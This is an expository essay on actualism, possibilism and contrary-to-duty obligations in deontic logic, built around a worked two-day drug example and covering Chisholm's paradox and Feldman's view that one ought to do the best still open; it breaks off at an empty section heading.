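# What an agent ought to do after a wrong step: the ideal plan or the best course still open

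## The question and a worked example

Moral philosophers and deontic logicians, who study the formal logic of obligation and permission, both ask what an agent ought to do when it has departed from its best course of action, or is going to. Its obligations may still follow the original best course, or they may change to take account of the departure, and the two answers can require opposite acts. Philosophers have worked on the problem since the 1960s, partly through puzzles about apology and compensation, and partly by arguing over whether people should allow for their own weaknesses when they decide what to do.

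In an invented case, a doctor treats a patient on Monday and again on Tuesday, each time with drug A or drug B. On some scale of benefit to the patient, two doses of A are worth 10, two doses of B are worth 7, and one dose of each is worth 0.

| | Tuesday: A | Tuesday: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday: A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Monday: B** | 0 | 7 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but published examples have a similar structure. *Actualism Has Control Issues* (Cohen and Timmerman 2016) describes a sadistic doctor who can cure a patient with two shots of one drug, or give him half as many years of life with two shots of another. If she mixes the shots, or gives fewer than two, he dies.

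### An error already made and an error still to come

Suppose the doctor gave B on Monday. That was wrong, because she could have given A on both days, which would have been better. It is now Tuesday. Under the best plan she would give A today, but A will now bring the patient nothing, while B will bring 7. Which ought she to give?

Most people will readily say B. It is harder to explain what happened to the obligation to give A. On Monday morning, the doctor had an obligation to give A on both Monday and Tuesday, and if someone ought to do two things together, it seems that she ought to do each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) lists this principle as "ought distributes through conjunction". It is a theorem of standard deontic logic, although some ethical theories reject it, as Nair (2021) points out in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*.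 If we accept it, the doctor had an obligation to give A on Tuesday. She then broke a different obligation, the one for Monday, and breaking one obligation does not usually cancel another.

On Monday morning, before she has given anything, the doctor is able to give A on both days, but in fact she would give B on Tuesday whatever she does or resolves to do that day. If she begins with A, the patient will get A-B and a benefit of 0, and if she begins with B, he will get B-B and a benefit of 7. Ought she to begin with A, as the best plan requires, or with B?

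Intuitions differ here. Nair introduces the issue with a case from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in which a man is invited to a former girlfriend's wedding. Going and behaving well would be best, staying away second best, and going and behaving badly worst. He could easily behave well, but if he went, he wouldn't. Such lapses may come from a lack of information or dexterity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concentrates on flaws of character, because these cause most of the disagreement. Suppose the doctor has a flaw of this kind. She knows that A should follow A, but on Tuesday she would still choose B.

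In both versions of the case, the best plan leads to 0 if the doctor follows it today, and B leads to 7. The versions differ in what she controls. On Tuesday she cannot change the fact that she did not give A on Monday, but on Monday, Tuesday's dose is still up to her. Goldman (1976), who later published as Holly M. Smith, defines this kind of control in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*. An agent is able now to do something later if there is a chain of acts such that she can perform the first, would be able to perform the second if she performed the first, and so on up to the act in question. The doctor meets this condition on Monday, because she can give A, and if she does, she will be able to give it again on Tuesday. That she would not give it again is a fact about her choices and does not remove her ability to do so.

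Cohen and Timmerman make the point with a conditional that is true of the doctor: if she gave A on Monday, she would give B on Tuesday. But she can give A twice, and if she did, the conditional would be false. Nothing anyone can do now would make a true sentence about last Monday false. A person can therefore treat her past errors as part of the circumstances, like the patient's weight and blood pressure, and still refuse to treat her future errors that way. Philosophers have long disputed whether this refusal is reasonable, and Sobel drew the distinction in the title of *Utilitarianism and past and future mistakes* (1976).

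### What "ought" means in these questions

Here, "obligation" means what an agent ought to do all things considered. English also has a narrower use, close to "duty", in which an obligation can remain in force even when it would be wrong to act on it. Goldman's example is a security guard whose duties include checking the back entrance at eleven. If a burglar is at the front entrance at eleven, the guard still has that duty, but he ought to go to the front. The two questions about the doctor concern what she ought to do all things considered. Nair cautions that "must" and "have to" express obligation better than "ought" does in ordinary English, and that philosophers use "ought" for it largely by convention.

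The obligations here are also objective, meaning that the facts determine them, including facts the agent does not know. A subjective obligation depends on what the agent believes or on what her evidence supports. Goldman illustrates the difference with another doctor, who gives penicillin for pneumonia to a patient with an undetected allergy to it. He does what is subjectively right but objectively wrong. Because the obligations are objective, it does not resolve the two-day case to say that the doctor cannot know on Monday what she will do on Tuesday. Even if she cannot, the question is what she ought to do given that she would in fact give B.

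This question is also separate from blame. A doctor who gives B on Tuesday after taking a wrong step may be doing what she now ought to do and still deserve reproach for what she did on Monday.

Obligations also have dates. The philosopher G. E. Moore apparently thought that an act that is right at one time is right at every time. Goldman shows a problem with this using a teacher who has promised her students a list of paper topics on Wednesday and arrives without one. If people can be obliged to do only what they are able to do, then on Wednesday she has no obligation to hand over a list, and on Moore's view she never had one, which excuses her far too easily. Goldman instead gives each "ought" two dates, one for the obligation and one for the act. As of Tuesday night, the teacher ought to hand over the list on Wednesday. As of Wednesday, she no longer ought to, but she has done wrong by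 violating the earlier obligation. With two dates, we can consistently say that, as of Monday morning, the doctor ought to give A on Tuesday and that, as of Tuesday, she ought to give B. The two claims could be consistent without both being true, and someone who thinks the ideal plan still binds the doctor will deny that she ought to give B.

### Plans, policies and accessible worlds

A plan here is a list of acts, one for each time. The doctor has four plans: A-A, A-B, B-A and B-B. A plan contains no instruction for an agent who has missed one of its acts. The best plan does include an act for Tuesday, but that act was meant to complete a course of A, and after a dose of B there is no course of A to complete.

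A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that names an act for every situation the agent could be in, including situations that only her own mistakes could produce. The doctor could be in three situations: Monday morning, Tuesday after a dose of A, and Tuesday after a dose of B. With two drugs to choose from in each, she has eight policies (2 × 2 × 2). Two of them lead to the best outcome, and both have her give A on Monday and A again on Tuesday. They differ only in what she does on a Tuesday that follows B. One has her give B again, for a benefit of 7, and the other has her give A, for no benefit. She never reaches that Tuesday if she follows either policy perfectly, so the two rank equally if policies are ranked by what happens when the agent follows them perfectly.

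Goldman describes something similar in a passage on what she calls "complexes of conditional decisions". A teacher can take home either her students' papers or some books. She might decide to grade the papers if she takes them, and to do research if she takes the books. Or she might make the same decision about the papers, but decide to watch television if she takes the books. Research is better than television, but Goldman's principles allow either decision, because both end with graded papers. So the best course does not by itself settle what an agent should do if she departs from it.

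An accessible world is a complete course of events that the agent can still bring about at a given time. The term comes from writers, such as Fred Feldman, who state their theories of obligation in terms of possible worlds. On Monday morning the doctor can reach worlds of all four kinds in the table. Once she has given B, she can reach only B-A and B-B worlds. The set of accessible worlds shrinks as time passes, even when no one does anything wrong. For example, Goldman, at her desk, can buy a Coke from the nearest vending machine if she gets up at once, but if she types for another minute, someone else will take the last can.

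Won's *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* describes a contrary-to-duty obligation as a conditional obligation "that tells us what to do when a primary duty is violated". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her; if the books are not back by the due date, you must pay a fine. For the doctor, the obvious example is "if you gave B on Monday, give B on Tuesday". Such obligations are hard to formalise without contradiction, a difficulty that goes back to a puzzle Roderick Chisholm posed in 1963.

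Another of the encyclopedia's examples is that if she will not keep her promise to him, she ought to call him. Here the violation has not happened yet. The doctor's counterpart would be "if you are going to give B on Tuesday, give B on Monday". The two sentences about the doctor have the same grammar, and each is plausible as a conditional. They differ in whether the agent can still make the "if" clause false, and so in whether she is entitled to take that clause as given and act on the rest.

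### Two simplifying assumptions

Most writers on future errors assume that an agent ought to bring about the best outcome she can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do so mainly to simplify the exposition, and the same question arises for any moral theory on which there is at least some reason to bring about good. The numbers in the table could also stand for something other than benefit. In one of Goldman's examples, a father has promised his wife never to buy the children bubble gum, and now the children are clamouring for it. Here the scores belong to the acts themselves, with −10 for breaking the promise, 6 for dividing the gum justly afterwards, and −3 for lying to the children. Someone who holds a theory built on duties of this kind still has to decide whether the father's likely conduct later bears on what he ought to do now.

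The other assumption, that there is a fact about what the doctor would do on Tuesday, is harder to treat as a mere convenience. Cohen and Timmerman argue in *Probabilism* that free action requires an open future, in which there are only probabilities of free choices and no truth in advance about which choice the agent would make. The question about future error still arises on this view, but the answer depends partly on probabilities. Let *r* be the probability that the doctor gives B on Tuesday, whatever she does on Monday. If each outcome is weighted by its probability, beginning with A is worth 10(1 − *r*) and beginning with B is worth 7*r*. The two are equal when *r* is 10/17, or about 59 per cent, and B is the better start when *r* is higher. In the original case *r* is 1, which keeps the disagreement about principle separate from any disagreement about risk.

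### The main answers

On one view, an agent ought to follow the ideal plan even after a wrong step, so the doctor who gave B on Monday still ought to give A on Tuesday. Feldman holds that an agent ought at any time to follow the best course still open at that time. The doctor therefore ought to begin with A on Monday, even if she would not continue with it, but if she wrongly gives B on Monday, she ought to give B on Tuesday. Other philosophers hold that she has both an ideal obligation, which depends on the best course that was open before anything went wrong, and an actual obligation, which depends on what is best given what is now settled, including past wrongs. Actualists hold that an agent ought to do whatever would in fact turn out better, given her own later failings, so the doctor ought to begin with B. Securitists hold that she ought to follow the best course she can secure by her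 present intentions, which is A-A if some resolution made on Monday would change what she does on Tuesday, and B-B if none would.

Actualism contrasts with possibilism, the view that an act is obligatory if it belongs to the best course the agent can follow, whether or not she would follow it through. Feldman is a possibilist.

"Actual obligation" and "actualism" come from different debates. The contrast between ideal and actual obligation belongs to deontic logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that José Carmo and Andrew Jones use it to deal with contrary-to-duty obligations. Actualism is a position in ethics about how much an agent's own future conduct bears on what the agent ought to do. The doctor in Feldman's example has an actual obligation to give B on Tuesday once the patient has had Monday's dose, even though Feldman rejects actualism.

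## The view that the ideal plan keeps its force

On the simplest view, the doctor's mistake changes nothing, and on Tuesday she still ought to give A. Hardly anyone would accept this advice about a real patient, but the principle behind it, that people do not get rid of a duty by breaking it, is much harder to give up.

Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, defend the principle with the rules of a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. A seaside owner with a fence has therefore broken no rule. An inland owner with a white fence has obeyed the colour rule but still broken the ban on fences, and must pay any fine for doing so. If putting up a fence cancelled the ban, as being by the sea does, there would be nothing to fine him for. Won makes a similar point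 about a woman who fails to turn up for jury service, which violates her legal duty to serve but does not weaken it.

The doctor, too, did something wrong on Monday only if she failed to meet a standard, and her failure cannot have abolished that standard. Someone who thinks the ideal plan still binds her will add that the standard also covered Tuesday. Deontic logicians have found this reasoning surprisingly difficult to state exactly.

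### Chisholm's four sentences

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O, read as "it ought to be that", to ordinary propositional logic. Its semantics sorts possible worlds into ideal ones, where everyone meets every obligation, and all the rest. O*p* is true if *p* holds in every ideal world. Two axioms matter here:

- K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*)
- D: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*

K is the principle that if *p* ought to hold, and it ought to be that *q* holds whenever *p* does, then *q* ought to hold too. D is the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The arrow is the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

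In Chisholm's 1963 example, a man's neighbours need his help. Saint Croix and Thomason (2014) call him Jones in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*. The table shows his situation beside the doctor's, where *m* means "the doctor gives A on Monday" and *t* means "the doctor gives A on Tuesday".

| | Chisholm's example | The two-day treatment | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours. | It ought to be that the doctor gives A on Monday. | O*m* |
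| 2 | It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | It ought to be that, if she gives A on Monday, she gives A on Tuesday. | O(*m* → *t*) |
| 3 | If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | If she does not give A on Monday, she ought not to give A on Tuesday. | ¬*m* → O¬*t* |
| 4 | He does not go. | She does not give A on Monday. | ¬*m* |

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The formulas, however, lead to a contradiction in four more lines:

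5. O*m* → O*t*, from line 2 and axiom K.
6. O*t*, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬*t*, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬*t*, from line 6 and axiom D.

Line 8 denies line 7.

The operator O governs the whole conditional in line 2 but only the second half in line 3. Changing the translation by moving O in either line removes the contradiction, but as Won shows, it also makes one of the four sentences redundant. If line 2 becomes *m* → O*t*, it follows from line 4, because a material conditional with a false first part is true. By the same reasoning, the fact that the doctor gave B would prove that if she gave A, she ought to do anything at all. If line 3 becomes O(¬*m* → ¬*t*), it follows from line 1, because the doctor gives A on Monday in every ideal world, so the conditional is true in all of them. But then O(¬*m* → *t*) follows as well, and the doctor who has given B has no more reason to give B again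 than to switch.

Dropping axiom D and accepting that the doctor faces a dilemma is no better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in every logic in this family, one pair of conflicting obligations makes everything obligatory, including things unrelated to the patient.

### Two kinds of detachment

Line 6 follows by deontic detachment, the rule that if we ought to do one thing, and ought to do another given that we do the first, then we ought to do the second. Line 7 follows by factual detachment, which starts from a fact instead of an obligation. The doctor did not give A on Monday, and if she did not give it then, she ought not to give it on Tuesday. So she ought not to give it on Tuesday.

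Both rules are hard to give up. Deontic detachment lets an agent turn a set of connected duties into a plan. Without factual detachment, conditional obligations would have no practical effect. According to the encyclopedia, the logician van Eck complained that we could not take such obligations seriously if they never led to unconditional ones. But if both rules apply without limit, an agent who breaks the first of two connected duties ends up with opposite obligations about the second.

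Someone who thinks the ideal plan still binds the doctor is relying on deontic detachment. The doctor ought to give A on Monday, and given that she does, she ought to give A on Tuesday, so she ought to give A on Tuesday. This argument does not depend on what she actually did on Monday.

### Ranking worlds

Standard deontic logic has only two grades of world. A-A is ideal, and the other three courses of treatment count as equally non-ideal, so the logic cannot express the idea that B-B is a better failure than B-A. Bengt Hansson (1969) and David Lewis (1974) developed logics that can. These logics use a "dyadic" operator, which takes two sentences. O(*q*/*p*) means that it ought to be that *q*, given *p*. We rank the possible worlds from better to worse, and O(*q*/*p*) is true if some world where *p* and *q* both hold ranks above every world where *p* holds and *q* does not. Roughly, O(*q*/*p*)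 is true if *q* holds in the best worlds where *p* holds.

If we rank the doctor's four courses by benefit, A-A comes first, B-B second, and the two mixtures last. The best course begins with A, so the first of Chisholm's sentences is true. The second and third are also true, because the best course that begins with A continues with A, and the best course that begins with B continues with B. All of this is compatible with her having given B, and none of the sentences follows from the others.

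Deontic detachment is valid in these logics. If the best worlds all begin with A, and the best worlds that begin with A all continue with A, then the best worlds all have A on Tuesday. Factual detachment is not valid, because the doctor's having given B does not put worlds that begin with B among the best. It follows that she ought to give A on Tuesday, and that she ought to give B only "given" that she began with B. This is a formal version of the view that the ideal plan keeps its force. The corresponding result for Jones is that he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming even though he is not, which Won calls "deeply unsatisfactory".

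Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, argue that the two rules go with different kinds of ought. In their version of the story, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to phone ahead, and if she doesn't, she ought not to phone. She does not buy it. In Lewis's logic, "Arabella ought to buy a ticket" means only that she buys one in ethically perfect worlds. This can be true but irrelevant to what she should do, because the actual world may be far from perfect. Loewer and Belzer therefore read Lewis's operator as an ideal or "prima facie" ought, which further facts can defeat. They contrast it with an actual ought, which nothing further can defeat. They find this second ought in a logic by Azizah al-Hibri that includes factual detachment and excludes deontic detachment.

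Al-Hibri's logic has a different weakness. It ignores time. Because Arabella does not buy the ticket, the logic implies that she ought not to phone, and it cannot express that she ought to have phoned while she could still buy one. It also implies that the doctor was never obliged, even on Monday morning, to give A on Tuesday.

Loewer and Belzer combine the two approaches by ranking whole histories and dating every actual obligation. At each moment, what ought to happen is whatever happens in all the best histories still possible. A conditional obligation leads to an actual one when its "if" clause is settled, meaning that nothing can now make it false, provided that no other fact, such as an allergy to B that appeared overnight, would alter the verdict. Deontic detachment also remains valid as long as the obligations have the same date. The doctor therefore has the two dated obligations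 that Goldman's scheme allows. As of Monday she ought to give A on Tuesday, and as of Tuesday she ought not to. Feldman also removes the contradiction by dating obligations.

If this is right, the person who tells the doctor to give A on Tuesday is relying on an ought that was true on Monday but no longer holds. I find nothing in the logic itself that forces this person to agree.

 

### Before, after and at the same time

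Dating the obligations works well in the doctor's case because her second duty falls after the violation, as the duty to apologise for a broken promise does. Some contrary-to-duty obligations fall before the violation, such as the duty to call a friend if you are not going to keep your promise to her. Loewer and Belzer touch on a case like this. Suppose Arabella could still phone but will not, and it would be better for her neither to buy the ticket nor to phone than to buy it and not phone. Loewer and Belzer "certainly do not want to conclude" that she ought not to buy the ticket, and they build their rules to block this conclusion. However, they offer no argument against it, and an actualist would draw it.

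Other contrary-to-duty obligations apply at the same time as the violation. The best-known example is Forrester's gentle murderer (1984). It is wrong to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. If someone does kill, then by factual detachment he ought to kill gently. Nobody can kill gently without killing, and in standard deontic logic, if we ought to do something, we ought to do whatever it entails. So he ought to kill. The ban on killing and the duty to kill gently apply to the same act at the same moment, so we cannot remove the conflict by saying that the ban lapsed before the duty began.

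The fence rules have the same structure, but they concern a state of affairs rather than an act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar set of rules: there must be no dog; if there is no dog, there must be no warning sign; if there is a dog, there must be a warning sign. When there is a dog, these rules produce a contradiction even in a logic with dates.

Prakken and Sergot respond by tying each secondary obligation to a context. "Kill gently" holds relative to situations in which the person kills, while "do not kill" holds without that restriction. Someone who has decided to kill and regards the killing as settled is still bound by the ban, because he can still stop. For the same reason, they reject the idea that such obligations are merely prima facie. If I have promised to have tea with a friend and my mother falls ill, I have to weigh the promise against her need,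 and one overrides the other. The ban on killing and the duty to kill gently don't need to be weighed in this way, because both apply, and someone who kills gently breaks the first and obeys the second.

This is the best case for a duty that outlasts its violation, but it does not extend to the doctor's choice on Tuesday. Prakken and Sergot allow an unconditional obligation to follow from a contextual one when the context is objectively settled, and they count the past as settled. They hold that once I have broken a promise, there can no longer be an obligation to keep it, and only the obligation to apologise remains. The fence owner can still take his fence down, so the ban is still useful to him as a guide. The doctor cannot take back Monday's dose, and giving A on Tuesday would not bring her any closer to having given it twice.

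### Rules and judgments

Won thinks that solutions based on dates leave out the most important case. Jones's situation has three versions. In the first, he can still catch the train to his neighbours, so he ought to go and to tell them he is coming. In the second, helping would have been good, but there are no trains, so it is no longer true that he ought to go, and he has violated nothing. In the third, Jones is a firefighter with a duty to help, and he has missed the last train. He ought not to say he is coming, but his duty to go still stands, and he has broken it. Dated obligations fit the first two versions, but only the firefighter's case contains both a violation and a new obligation arising from it.

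According to Won, an adequate account of the firefighter must meet three requirements. It must allow that his duty is in force even though he does not fulfil it. It must let us infer from his failure that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. And it must not leave him with a conflict, since he is not torn about what to do. Won argues that theories that rank worlds can meet any two requirements but not all three.

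The difficulty comes from whether we count the actual world among the best. If we do, factual detachment is valid, but no one can fail to do what he ought, because whatever ought to happen does happen. If we do not, people can violate their duties, but factual detachment fails and the new obligation does not follow. We might design a theory that allows violations and keeps factual detachment, but then Jones ought to go and ought not to tell his neighbours. In such a theory, this means he goes without telling them in all the best worlds, although by Chisholm's second sentence he ought to tell them if he goes.

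Won's solution is to distinguish two uses of "ought". Some ought-sentences express rules, which determine which options are preferable to others and stay in force when people break them. Others express judgments about what is best in the circumstances, which we reach by applying the rules to the options that remain. "Jones ought to go" expresses a rule and "Jones ought not to tell them he is coming" expresses a judgment, so we cannot combine them into a single obligation to go without telling them.

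In the doctor's case, the rules are the first three of Chisholm's sentences, and her judgment on Tuesday is that she ought to give B. "She ought to give A on Tuesday" is neither a rule nor a correct judgment. The duty she broke on Monday and the conditional linking the two doses still hold from the ideal plan, but together they no longer support a second dose of A.

A defender of the ideal plan could reply that the hospital's protocol might instead have been "give A on Monday and give A on Tuesday". The second half would then be a rule in its own right, and the doctor would break it by giving B. But she would still be right to give B, because that would do her patient the most good. The only difference would be that she had violated the protocol twice.

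### Which possibilities are open

Saint Croix and Thomason trace the trouble to something more basic than conditionals, because it arises without them. Jones ought to help his neighbours, but he will not, so he ought to tell them that he is not going to. Standard deontic logic lets us combine two obligations into one, so it follows that Jones ought to help his neighbours and tell them that he is not going to help. Logicians call results of this kind the "pragmatic oddity". The result is worse in the doctor's case. If she ought to give A on Monday and ought not to give A on Tuesday, then she ought to give A followed by B, a treatment worth 0.

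Saint Croix and Thomason hold that the truth of an ought-sentence depends on which possibilities the speaker treats as open. They illustrate this with a two-round card game. Jones wins $500 if he picks a face card both times, $350 if he picks none, $250 if he picks one only in the second round, and nothing if he picks one only in the first. A king lies on the left and a six on the right. He ought to begin with the king, but he takes the six. An onlooker can now say truly that he ought to choose right again, since that pays $350 and the king would pay $250. The onlooker could also say that Jones "ought to be choosing left right now", thinking of how the game would stand if he had started with the king. Saint Croix and Thomason call this second use of "ought" impractical. The two remarks do not conflict, because no single set of open possibilities makes both true.

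The same goes for the doctor. She ought to give B on Tuesday if we consider only courses that begin with B, and A if we consider only courses that begin with A. Someone who insists on the ideal plan is therefore right about what she ought to do on Tuesday after starting with B, but she can no longer start with B.

This account does not by itself separate past errors from future ones. Saying "she gave B on Monday" removes the courses that begin with A from consideration, and saying "she will give B on Tuesday" can likewise remove those that end with A. B-B is the best of the courses that end with B, so relative to those courses she ought to begin with B. Saint Croix and Thomason propose a default for practical uses of "ought", which is to take as given whatever is beyond the agent's control and leave open whatever is within it. By that default, Monday's dose is fixed on Tuesday, but Tuesday's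 dose is still open on Monday. However, the default is a claim about how people normally interpret one another, and someone who thinks the doctor should plan around her weakness can ask why she should deliberate in the normal way.

### What the ideal is still for

A doctor who gives up the ideal plan as a guide to Tuesday's dose still has obligations from before. Prakken and Sergot imagine someone who ought to go to a neighbour's birthday party and later pay his taxes. He misses the party, so all the futures that were ideal beforehand are now out of reach, but he still has to pay his taxes. A logic that only picks out new best futures after each violation does not guarantee that this obligation remains. Prakken and Sergot conclude that the new ideals should resemble the old ones as closely as possible, but they find this requirement difficult to make precise.

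Suppose the doctor also ought to record each dose. If she gives the wrong drug, B, on Monday, she still ought to record Tuesday's dose, because the record is as useful after B as it would have been after A. But a second dose of A was worth giving only because of the first dose. So parts of an ideal plan can still guide an agent after a wrong step, but only where their value did not depend on the step she missed.

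We also need the ideal to describe the mistake. In Loewer and Belzer's system, whatever is settled at a time also ought to be the case at that time, because it holds in every history that remains. So on Tuesday, it ought to be that the doctor gave B on Monday. Loewer and Belzer acknowledge how disturbing this sounds, using the example of Hitler's murder of millions of Jews, and respond with Thomason's distinction between contexts of deliberation and contexts of judgment. When we deliberate, we consider only what we can still bring about, whereas when we judge, we ask what ought to have happened given what was possible at an earlier moment. They add an operator for the ought of judgment, which lets us say on Tuesday that the doctor should have given A on Monday. A colleague reviewing the case would need that judgment to explain why the patient gained 7 when he could have gained 10, but it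 gives the doctor no reason to choose A for the next dose.

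## Feldman's view: the best that is still open

Fred Feldman applies the same rule to the doctor's choices on Monday and Tuesday. At each moment, she ought to do what she does in the best course of events that she can still bring about. He stated an early version of this view in *World Utilitarianism* (1975) and developed it in *Doing the Best We Can* (1986). The view needs no special provision for people who have already gone wrong. After a mistake, an agent has fewer courses of events to choose from, and she ought to follow the best of those.

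### From acts to worlds

Feldman traces the book to "a marvelous little paper" by Hector-Neri Castañeda, who argued in 1968 that act utilitarianism contradicts itself. Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is obligatory if and only if it would produce more good than any alternative. In his introductory comments to *World utilitarianism* (1997), Feldman uses the example of tying his shoes to explain the problem. Suppose that tying both shoes would do more good than anything else he could do in that time, so he ought to tie both. It seems to follow that he ought to tie the right shoe and that he ought to tie the left. But if each act is obligatory, and each is an alternative to the other, then each must do more good than the other, which is impossible.

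The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to rescue the theory. Lars Bergström replied that two acts are alternatives only if the agent cannot do both. Fred Westphal proposed comparing each act only with other acts that the agent could do at the same time. Harold Zellner then gave a case that this restriction does not solve. Tom, a teacher, would do best to drive to campus and teach his classes. It would be second best to lend his car to two people for a date, and worst to drive to campus and skip class. If he drove to campus, he would skip class. Driving to campus and teaching is therefore the best thing he can do, but driving to campus, judged by what would follow, is worse than lending the car.

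The doctor who would give B on Tuesday whatever happens is in Tom's position. An act utilitarian has to say that she ought to give A on both days and ought not to give A on Monday.

Feldman kept the principle that an obligation to do two things implies an obligation to do each, though one could respond to Castañeda by denying it. He changed the theory of value instead. Act utilitarianism had assigned moral status to possible acts one at a time, and he thought Castañeda had shown the need for "a thoroughgoing reconception" of it. In Feldman's theory, value belongs to whole possible worlds, and an act is right or wrong because of the worlds in which the agent does it.

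### The definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Feldman's central definition from the 1986 book. In slightly different words, a person S ought, as of a time *t*, to see to it that *p* if and only if:

- *p* occurs in some world accessible to S at *t*, and
- no accessible world in which *p* does not occur is as good as that one, or better.

Here *p* is a state of affairs, such as the doctor's giving A on Tuesday, W is the set of worlds accessible to S at *t*, and V(*w*) is the value of a world *w*. The condition is that W contains a world *w* where *p* holds and V(*w*) > V(*w*′) for every world *w*′ in W where *p* fails.

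Cresswell's *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005) reports that Feldman takes the notion of a world as primitive, but thinks of a world as the conjunction of all the states of affairs that occur in it. A world therefore includes the past as well as the future, and everything that happens besides the patient's treatment. "A-A" stands for an enormous number of worlds that differ in details such as what the doctor has for lunch. The table of benefits omits these differences on the assumption that they do not affect the ranking.

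Only accessible worlds count. Arregui (2014), in *Detaching If-Clauses from Should*, discusses a related notion from Feldman's book, that of what ought to be the case rather than what a particular person ought to do. For that notion, a world is accessible at a time if nothing that has physically happened by then rules it out. For personal obligation, the world must be accessible to the agent. It may be physically possible that a colleague will walk in and take over the patient's care, but the doctor cannot count that as one of her options. Neither definition depends on how likely a world is or whether the agent is inclined to bring it about.

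The ranking of worlds comes from outside the theory. In *Two questions about pleasure* (1997), Feldman writes that his account of obligation "does not tell us what makes one world better than another". Someone who ranks worlds by how much pleasure they contain would reach different conclusions about what people ought to do from someone who ranks them by several goods. Worlds can also tie for best. If the doctor can give the drug with water or with juice, and some of the best worlds include water and others juice, she has no obligation to choose either drink, because for each there is an equally good world without it.

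The date *t* is the date of the obligation, and *p* can contain its own date. Goldman also uses these two dates, but Feldman derives the change in obligation from a change in the set of accessible worlds.

### Working through the treatment

The table below gives the worlds accessible to the doctor at each point where she might have to choose.

| As of | Accessible worlds and their values | What she ought to do |
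|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | A-A (10), B-B (7), A-B (0), B-A (0) | Give A on Monday and A on Tuesday |
| Tuesday, after A | A-A (10), A-B (0) | Give A |
| Tuesday, after B | B-B (7), B-A (0) | Give B |

On Monday morning, the best world open to her is worth 10, and in it she gives A on both days. Any world in which she omits A on either day is worth 7 or 0. So as of Monday, she ought to give A on Monday and she ought to give A on Tuesday.

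Suppose she gives B. On Tuesday only two of the four worlds are still accessible. The one in which she gives B again is worth 7 and the one in which she gives A is worth 0, so as of Tuesday she ought to give B, and giving A fails the test.

"As of Monday, she ought to give A on Tuesday" and "As of Tuesday, she ought to give B on Tuesday" are therefore both true, and remain so. The first depends on which worlds were accessible on Monday, and Tuesday's events cannot change that. So we can still say on Tuesday, or years later, that she did wrong.

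The table lists an act for each of the doctor's three situations, so it amounts to a policy. It also breaks the tie between the two policies that lead to A-A. Feldman's definition rules out the policy that would have her give A after B, because it compares worlds again at each point.

This depends on a ranking that distinguishes some failures from others. Zimmerman (1995), in *Prima Facie Obligation and Doing the Best One Can*, defends a theory very close to Feldman's and shows that non-consequentialists can use it. A Kantian might assign 1 to the world in which an agent never violates the moral law and 0 to every other world. Or the Kantian might count violations, so that a world with one ranks above a world with two.

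Zimmerman offers these only as illustrations of how flexible the theory is, but they give very different results after a wrong step. If an agent has three duties to perform in turn and breaks the first, every world then accessible to her contains that breach. On the all-or-nothing ranking these worlds are all worth 0, so none is better than any other, and she is no longer obliged to perform either of the remaining duties. If violations add up, the breach lowers the value of all the accessible worlds equally, and the best of them is still the one in which she performs both. Standard deontic logic, with its two grades of world, has the same defect as the all-or-nothing ranking.

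### Conditional obligations

Feldman treats obligations with an "if" separately from absolute obligations, which here means those without an "if", such as the doctor's obligation as of Monday to give A on Monday. He published a paper called *Obligations, Absolute, Conditioned and Conditional* in 1983, and his 1986 book has one part on absolute obligation and another called "Iffy Oughts".

Cresswell gives a version of Feldman's definition of conditional obligation. As of *t*, S ought to see to it that *q*, given *p*, if and only if, among the accessible worlds where *p* occurs, there is one with *q* that is better than every one without *q*. This is the ordinary definition restricted to the accessible worlds where *p* occurs. Cresswell adds that an unconditional obligation is then an obligation conditional on a tautology, a sentence such as "either it rains or it doesn't" that is true in every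 world and so excludes none.

In two of the worlds accessible as of Monday morning, the doctor gives B that day. B-B is worth 7 and B-A is worth 0. So as of Monday she ought to give B on Tuesday, given that she gives B on Monday. The same reasoning shows that she ought to give A on Tuesday, given that she gives A on Monday.

These are the two conditional sentences in Chisholm's puzzle. The other two are that she ought to give A on Monday and that she does not. All four are true on Monday morning. They imply that, as of Monday, she ought to give A on Tuesday, but not that, as of Monday, she ought to give B on Tuesday. The contradiction does not arise because it requires opposite obligations as of the same date, and she acquires the obligation to give B only later.

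Adding dates to obligations would not have been enough to produce this result. In *The Problem of Conditional Obligation*, a dissertation that Feldman supervised, DeCew (1978) argues that adding times to standard deontic logic solves only some of the problems about conditional obligation. If O(*p* → *q*) expresses a conditional obligation, a forbidden act still conditionally obligates us to do anything at all. In DeCew's example, if someone ought not to lie, then lying conditionally obligates him to blow up the universe. Adding "as of Monday" to both obligations does not stop the inference.

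Feldman's definition does prevent it, because what a liar ought to do depends on what happens in the best accessible worlds in which he lies, and the universe still exists in those worlds.

DeCew also points out that conditional obligations can change when we add to the condition. If Smith has borrowed $50 from Jones, he ought to pay it back, but he no longer has to if Jones has also forgiven the loan. The formula O(*p* → *q*) cannot express this, because it implies O((*p* and *r*) → *q*) for any *r*. Feldman's account allows for it, because Smith can repay the money in all the best worlds where he borrows it without repaying it in all the best worlds where he borrows it and Jones forgives the loan.

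Lewis's logic has both these advantages. DeCew objected that Lewis had analysed what ought to be the case under a condition, whereas the important question for ethics is what someone ought to do. In Feldman's account, a conditional obligation belongs to an agent at a time and depends only on the worlds accessible to that agent then.

### When the condition is settled

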